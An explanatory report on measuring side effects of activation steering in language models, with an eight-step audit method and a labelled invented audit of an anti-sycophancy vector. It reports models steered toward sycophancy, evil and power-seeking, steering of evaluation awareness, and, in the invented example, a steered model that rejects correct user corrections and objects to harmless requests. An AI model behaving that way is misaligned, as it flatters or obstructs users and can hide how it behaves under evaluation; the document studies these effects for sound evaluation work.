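Researchers computed difference-of-means vectors for six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, at each attention head. They scored each head by the dot product between its contribution and the vector for its whole attention layer. Three heads in a single layer stood out for every persona, in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then prompted Qwen2.5-7B to adopt a persona and zeroed the outputs of those three heads, then those of high-scoring heads in two other layers. The persona became much weaker, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.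 Zeroing random heads didn't have this effect.

Izawa and colleagues compared steering at these three heads with steering at other sites, including the residual stream. For each site, they measured the highest average trait score that steering reached while a judge still rated the text's coherence at 80 or more out of 100. This makes the comparison fair, because every site has to meet the same standard of quality. Steering the three heads was best in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 on Llama-3.1-8B. When the goal was to make Qwen2.5-7B humorous, steering the heads scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 and 29.6 for two sites in the residual stream.

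The exceptions on Llama-3.1-8B all involved increasing evil, sycophancy or hallucination. When the researchers increased such traits, steering the residual stream also sometimes did less harm to MMLU scores and instruction following. They suggest that harmful responses depend on more than style and involve circuits outside these heads.

Coherence is a more demanding test than benchmark accuracy. In the residual-stream experiments, MMLU changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. But steering can also change personality in unwanted ways while the text stays coherent, and Izawa and colleagues didn't score the other five personas when they steered one.

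That omission matters because the same three heads stood out for all six personas. Steering humour through those heads might avoid disturbing the model's knowledge but still make the model more sycophantic. Repeating Ong and colleagues' measurements with head-level steering, at strengths that match the intended effect of ordinary steering, would show whether head-level steering separates traits or only keeps the text readable. Finding these heads may also be harder in larger models, since similar heads were spread over several layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B.

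## What should a fuller side-effect audit include?

A fuller audit measures changes in a steered model's style, persona, calibration, sycophancy and reasoning as well as its accuracy, and sets limits on those changes before testing begins. No study discussed so far did all of this. Each of the eight steps below draws on published practice, but the combination is new and nobody has tested it as a whole. Most of the steps also apply to ablation, although ablation has no strength setting to choose.

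### Step 1: State the goal and the limits

The auditor first writes down what the steering vector should change, by how much, and which side effects would make it unacceptable. For a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the goal might be to halve the model's agreement with false claims while lowering its agreement with true claims by no more than three percentage points. The auditor needs to set these limits before seeing the results, because a developer who already has a working vector will be tempted to call its side effects small.

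In their SteerCheck study, Luo and colleagues fixed their tests, thresholds and stopping rules before they saw the corresponding outputs. This is rare in related work. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and found no case where the researchers had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

### Step 2: Check that only the intervention differs

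An outdated chat template or a different storage format can cause changes that look like side effects, as Fafuła found with ablated models. To rule these out, Fafuła compared hashes (short fingerprints that change if a file changes) of every weight file, configuration, tokenizer and template, then checked that the original and ablated models received the same tokens. Fafuła also used six sensitive prompts to confirm that the models were correctly labelled. The originals refused nearly all of them, and the ablated versions refused at most 17%.

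A steering vector can also be checked with little compute by setting α to zero. The steering code should then reproduce the unsteered model's token probabilities, apart from rounding. Both versions should run on the same hardware with the same batch size, because these settings can change a model's responses even when sampling is turned off (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026, *When LLMs get significantly worse*).

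The limit on response length also affects what an audit can detect. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, a 64-token limit cut off nearly every response. That many tokens is enough to see whether a model opens by agreeing, but not whether it would add a caveat later.

### Step 3: Choose a strength

The auditor runs the vector at several strengths and rejects those that produce broken text, using checks such as Ong and colleagues' limits on perplexity and repetition. Rejecting the whole strength is better than deleting only the broken responses, because the remaining prompts may be easier, which would make the comparison with the unsteered model unfair.

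Buchan tried eight strengths from 0 to 4. At least 88% of responses were valid at strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68% were valid at 4. Raising the strength from 1 to 2 lowered agreement on sycophantic topics from 33% to 9%, but also lowered agreement with established facts from 78% to 72%. This tradeoff would not have been visible if only strength 2 had been reported, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the limits from step 1.

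An audit should use separate sets of prompts for choosing a strength and for the final tests. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on their full set of English evaluation prompts, and acknowledge that this may have made the results at that strength look somewhat better than they would on new prompts.

### Step 4: Compare with three alternatives

A fuller audit should include a second run of the unsteered model. Kübler and colleagues found that answers often flip between right and wrong even when nobody has modified the model. They also cite work in which changes that should have had no effect moved a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%. If 12% of answers flip under steering and 8% flip in a second unsteered run, the 12% figure alone greatly overstates the effect of steering.

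A fuller audit should include **random vectors of equal length** as controls. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* measured persona scores under one of the post's vectors and under a random control. The vector raised power-seeking from 19 to 33, but the control raised it to 24, so about a third of the rise could come from disturbing the model in any direction. Agreeableness fell from 77 to 62 with the vector but was 78 with the control, so that fall looks specific to the vector. The commenter described the work as rushed, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

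One random vector isn't enough to judge significance. With B random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so an auditor needs at least 19 to reach 5%. Luo and colleagues began with 100 vectors in each of three control groups. After correction for the three comparisons, the smallest p-value they could have obtained was about 0.03, above their threshold of 0.01. They then increased each group to 320 vectors.

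An audit should compare steering with a prompt that has the same intended effect, to show whether steering is worth using at all. On two Gemma-2 models, Yang and colleagues found that any steering method with a stronger intended effect than their main prompting method also had larger side effects on average. On the smaller model, prompting raised expression of the requested concept by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2, and lowered the relevance of responses by 0.11. The strongest steering method raised expression by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48. The average gives eleven measures equal weight, so a developer who cares mainly about one of them might prefer a different method.

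### Step 5: Run a fixed set of tests

Auditors should run the same tests on every version of the model, using the same questions wherever possible. The table lists a minimum set, including the measures for steps 6 and 7.

| Dimension | Measure | Main control | Common false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right | Second unsteered run | Equal accuracy means equal answers |
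| Style | Judged hedging, formality and detail, with word count | Prompt with the same intended effect | A longer answer is a more thorough one |
| Persona | Traits judged in free text | Random vectors of equal length | A questionnaire shows how the model behaves |
| Calibration | Calibration error and Brier score | Unsteered model on the same questions | Less hedging means worse calibration |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with true and false claims, reported separately | Same questions with no claim from the user | More disagreement means more honesty |
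| Faithfulness | Hidden cue use | Prompt that gives reasoning of equal length | Longer reasoning is more faithful |
| Unlisted changes | Validated descriptions of differences | Two sets of unsteered responses | Every part of a validated description is true |
| Extended use | Scores at the first and last turn, and actions taken | Unsteered model on the same tasks | A single-turn pass covers long tasks |

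The direction of answer flips shows whether accuracy has really changed. If 100 answers flip between right and wrong and steering has no effect on accuracy, about 50 should go from right to wrong. Chance would produce 65 or more only about 0.2% of the time. With this kind of test and enough questions, Kübler and colleagues could attribute accuracy losses as small as 0.3% to a change in the model.

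Luo and colleagues' results show why an audit should report two sycophancy scores, one for when the user is wrong and one for when the user is right. They steered two models against sycophancy and tested them on 64 facts, using one prompt of each kind per fact. The vector improved the score for incorrect users on both models and with both scoring methods, but it kept the score for correct users within the preset limit in only one of the four cases. In the other three, the effect looked more like general opposition to the user than factual correction.

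### How can a test show that nothing changed?

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that steering had no effect, or that the test was too small to detect one. Equivalence testing distinguishes these cases by checking whether the data rule out any change larger than a chosen margin.

The usual method is TOST, short for two one-sided tests. One test asks whether the change is above the lower limit and the other whether it is below the upper limit, each with a 5% risk of error. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin:

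interval = difference ± 1.645 × standard error

Suppose a score changes by 0.5 points and the margin is 2 points in either direction. With a standard error of 0.8, the interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.8, so the test supports equivalence. With a standard error of 1.5, it runs from about −2.0 to 3.0, so a rise of more than 2 points is still plausible.

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the noisier one is further from significance. A developer who treats "no significant difference" as "no side effect" can therefore pass the audit more easily by running a smaller test. Under equivalence testing, a small test is usually inconclusive.

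A change can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' accuracy on English and Korean puzzles and found significant differences for four models. These differences were at most 4.8 points, within a 10-point margin, so the paper calls them "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

For many side effects, only a change in one direction is harmful, so the auditor needs only the lower or upper end of the interval. When three people rated the responses in Luo and colleagues' experiment, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite 3 points more likely to state the right fact to users who were correct. The lower end of the interval was a 6-point fall, within the 10-point limit, so the model passed.

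### Who decides how much change is too much?

Choosing a margin is a value judgement about what users should have to tolerate, and statistics can't settle it. Critics could fairly object that a lenient margin would let almost any vector pass. A 10-point margin may suit a comparison between languages, but few people would accept a 10-point rise in compliance with dangerous requests.

Auditors can still justify their choice of margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale because that was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators. It also reported results for margins of 5 and 7. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a 5-point margin to compare the top-scoring models because those models scored 30 to 48 points above another group.

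The margin, meaning the largest change the auditor considers acceptable, is a value judgement. If the audit leaves it out, the threshold in effect becomes whatever change the sample is large enough to detect. If the auditor publishes the interval around the measured change, readers who disagree with the margin can apply their own.

### What is the smallest change the test can detect?

At the usual 5% threshold, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.8 standard errors. That is 2.2 points if the standard error is 0.8 points, and 4.2 points if it is 1.5. In the second case, finding no change is very weak evidence against a 2-point side effect.

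Showing equivalence also takes more data than a quick benchmark run provides. For compressed models, Singh estimates that showing equivalence on MMLU takes 962 questions for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. These figures are best read as minimums, because equivalence requires both one-sided tests to pass, and at those sample sizes that happens only about 60% of the time when the true difference is zero. To reach the intended 80%, the constant in Singh's formula should be about 8.56 instead of 6.18, which raises the 2-point figure to about 3,000 questions. If the true difference isn't zero, even more questions are needed.

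Requiring a vector to pass every test can also reject harmless vectors. If a harmless vector has an 80% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, its chance of passing all eight is 17%. The auditor should therefore use more data for each test than it would need on its own, and report "inconclusive" separately from "failed".

Planting a known effect is a good way to check that a test works. Luo and colleagues recommend adding directions with a known similarity to the real vector and recording how similar they must be before the test detects them. For rare behaviours, an audit can use simple counts to put an upper limit on the true rate. If a harmful response never appears in 300 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

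### Do people agree with the judge?

An audit should have people check any LLM judge separately for each behaviour, using responses from every version of the model, without knowing which version wrote each one. Ong and colleagues' judge met their standard on only four of 15 behaviours, so we can't assume that a judge that scores empathy well will also score initiative well.

The sample also has to be large enough. A correlation of 0.7 between judge and rater on 20 responses is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.4 to 0.9. With 100 responses, the range narrows to about 0.6 to 0.8.

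A judge's scores can correlate well with human scores and still be biased on steered text. For example, the judge might score steered responses 0.3 points too low because they often contain an unusual phrase that the vector introduces. The auditor should therefore compare the average gap between judge and human scores on steered text with the gap on unsteered text. If the gaps differ, part of the apparent side effect comes from the judge.

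Simple scoring programs should also be checked against human judgement. Buchan used a program to label responses as agreement or disagreement, and its labels matched human judgement in 95–96% of cases in a sample of 100. Luo and colleagues required their LLM judge to score 0.80 on a measure of classification accuracy. It scored 0.56, so they based their conclusions on 4,104 human ratings instead. Their raters agreed almost perfectly, but partly because the responses varied so little. Every response was relevant and all but one were coherent.

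### Step 6: Search for changes nobody listed

No list of tests can cover every side effect, so an audit should also include an automated search for unexpected changes. Pope and colleagues used such a search to find that ten factual edits had made a model write about Belarus, which nobody would have thought to check. At their reported rate, generating and testing 200 descriptions of possible differences would cost about $18.

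The auditor can first run the same search on two sets of responses from the unsteered model, where it should find almost no differences. The auditor then needs to test any difference found between the steered and unsteered models directly on new prompts, because a validated description may contain false claims.

Pope and colleagues warn that their method examines typical responses and may miss rare or adversarial failures. An audit therefore can't establish that a vector has no side effects, but it can establish that certain changes are smaller than a stated size on certain kinds of prompt, which is much more than a stable benchmark score can do.

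### Step 7: Repeat the tests in realistic use

Most evidence on side effects comes from single responses. In a long conversation, the model also reads its own earlier steered text, so a small shift could grow. In agent tasks, where a model takes actions over many steps, small changes can add up even without this feedback. If steering raises the chance of a serious mistake from 1% to 2% per step, the chance of at least one such mistake in 50 steps rises from 39% to 64%.

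The auditor should compare scores at the start and end of each conversation, and record the model's actions as well as its text. Switching the vector off halfway through some conversations would help show whether a later change comes from the vector itself or from text the model wrote while the vector was on. Fafuła's stock predictions came from a system of several cooperating agents, but the experiment repeated only one decision and left out the later stage. It therefore shows that ablation can change an agent's decision, but not whether such changes accumulate.

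Side effects can also grow when prompts differ from those used to build the vector. Yang and colleagues tested English-trained interventions on Gemma-2-2B in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With difference-of-means vectors, the intended effect was the same as in English, at 0.31 on a 2-point scale, but relevance loss grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and fluency loss from 0.26 to 0.58. Measuring only the intended effect would have missed these increases.

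Some developers already run steered models in their safety assessments. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses experiments Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which it steered the model's awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's system card for its Mythos model reports that amplifying vectors for negative emotions made destructive tool calls less common. These experiments use steering to learn about a model, not to certify that a steered version is fit to use. They would still benefit from the same controls, since researchers could mistake a side effect for the effect under study.

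### Step 8: Report every result

Singh proposes five requirements for anyone who claims that two models are equivalent:

1. State the margin.
2. Run a paired test at that margin.
3. Report flips beside the net change.
4. Compare the sample size with the number required.
5. Release the results for each question.

None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with per-question results for the tasks it relied on, and five came with too little information for readers to assess them numerically.

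For steering, the report should also include the vector, layer, strength, prompts and random seeds, along with failed predictions, abandoned runs and tests that found nothing. Luo and colleagues kept their failed and aborted runs, and Ong and colleagues disclosed that they had steered three vectors at 2.5 times the strength their later checks would have allowed. These details let readers judge how much a favourable result depended on choices made during the study.

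### Is a full audit too expensive?

Computing is a modest part of an audit's cost for small models. Ong and colleagues used about 180 to 210 GPU-hours per model to measure 67 behaviours under roughly 50 vectors, or about four GPU-hours per vector. Adding 20 random vectors at one strength, a second unsteered run and a prompt would bring the total for one vector to about 20 GPU-hours. Larger models and long agent tasks would need considerably more.

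People's time is likely to be the larger expense. If two people each rate 100 responses for 15 behaviours and spend a minute on each rating, that takes 50 hours. An auditor can save much of this time by running the quickest tests first and stopping when a vector clearly fails one. Yang and colleagues ran inexpensive benchmarks on all 500 of their concepts and expensive ones on only 50. Kübler and colleagues cut a benchmark almost in half by removing questions whose answers were unlikely to flip, and still kept most of the questions whose answers did flip. An auditor can then detect a loss with fewer questions, but accuracy on those questions no longer represents accuracy on the full benchmark.

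The thoroughness of the audit should also depend on how the intervention will be used. A researcher exploring a vector for an afternoon may need only steps 2 to 4, but a company that plans to steer a model for thousands of users has much less reason to skip the rest.

### An invented audit of a vector against sycophancy

The company, model and numbers in this example are invented. A company runs an 8-billion-parameter model that helps students with homework. The model agrees with 40% of students' false claims, and the company has a steering vector that might reduce this rate. The company wants a rate of 20% or less, and it sets the limits in the table below before testing.

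The auditor confirms that the steered and unsteered models receive identical tokens, then tries four steering strengths. At strength 2, one response in eight repeats itself, so the auditor rejects that strength. On a separate set of claims, the model agrees with 30% of the false ones at strength 0.5, 18% at 1 and 11% at 1.5. The auditor chooses 1, the weakest strength that meets the goal. The auditor then writes a prompt asking the model to correct mistakes, and adjusts it until the prompted model also agrees with 18% of the false claims.

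In the main tests, both versions again agree with 18% of false claims. The intervals in the table are for the change from the unsteered to the steered model.

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Prompted | 90% interval | Limit | Steered result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 1,000 true claims | 96% | 89% | 95% | −8.5 to −5.5 points | Fall of 3 | Fails |
| Accuracy on 3,000 questions | 68.0% | 67.5% | 67.9% | −1.5 to 0.5 points | Change of 2 | Passes |
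| Calibration error | 6 points | 7 points | 6 points | −0.4 to 2.4 points | Rise of 3 | Passes |
| Warmth (1 to 4) | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −0.26 to −0.14 | Fall of 0.3 | Passes |
| Hidden cue use | 50% | 55% | 52% | −10 to 20 points | Rise of 10 | Inconclusive |

Accuracy alone would have shown no problem with the vector, although 12% of answers flipped. The steered model fails on true claims, where even the favourable end of the interval is well beyond the limit. A second unsteered run again gives 96% agreement, and none of 20 random vectors lowers agreement below 94%, so noise and general disturbance don't explain the fall. Human raters confirm the loss of warmth, but the prompt causes the same loss, so it probably comes with correcting students more often.

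The test of hidden cue use is too small, with only 60 responses from each version following the cue. The interval includes both a clear improvement and a serious decline, so the auditor records the result as unresolved.

Next, an open-ended search tests 60 descriptions for about $5. One validated description is that the steered model objects to requests that contain no claim. It objects to 9% of 500 new requests of this kind, compared with 2% for the unsteered model and 3% for the prompted model. In longer conversations where students correctly point out a mistake in the model's work, the steered model accepts 66% of the corrections, compared with 85% for the unsteered model and 83% for the prompted model. When the steered model edits students' programs, it also more often rejects a correct account of the bug and changes the wrong line.

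The company rejects the vector. Lowering its strength to 0.5 would miss the goal. The prompt reaches the goal and keeps agreement with true claims within the limit, with an interval of −2.2 to 0.2 points. The company adopts the prompt and publishes the results for all versions. The prompt's effect on hidden cue use is also unresolved, so the company tells teachers not to rely on the model's written reasoning to check its answers until a test with about 310 cue-following responses from each version is complete.
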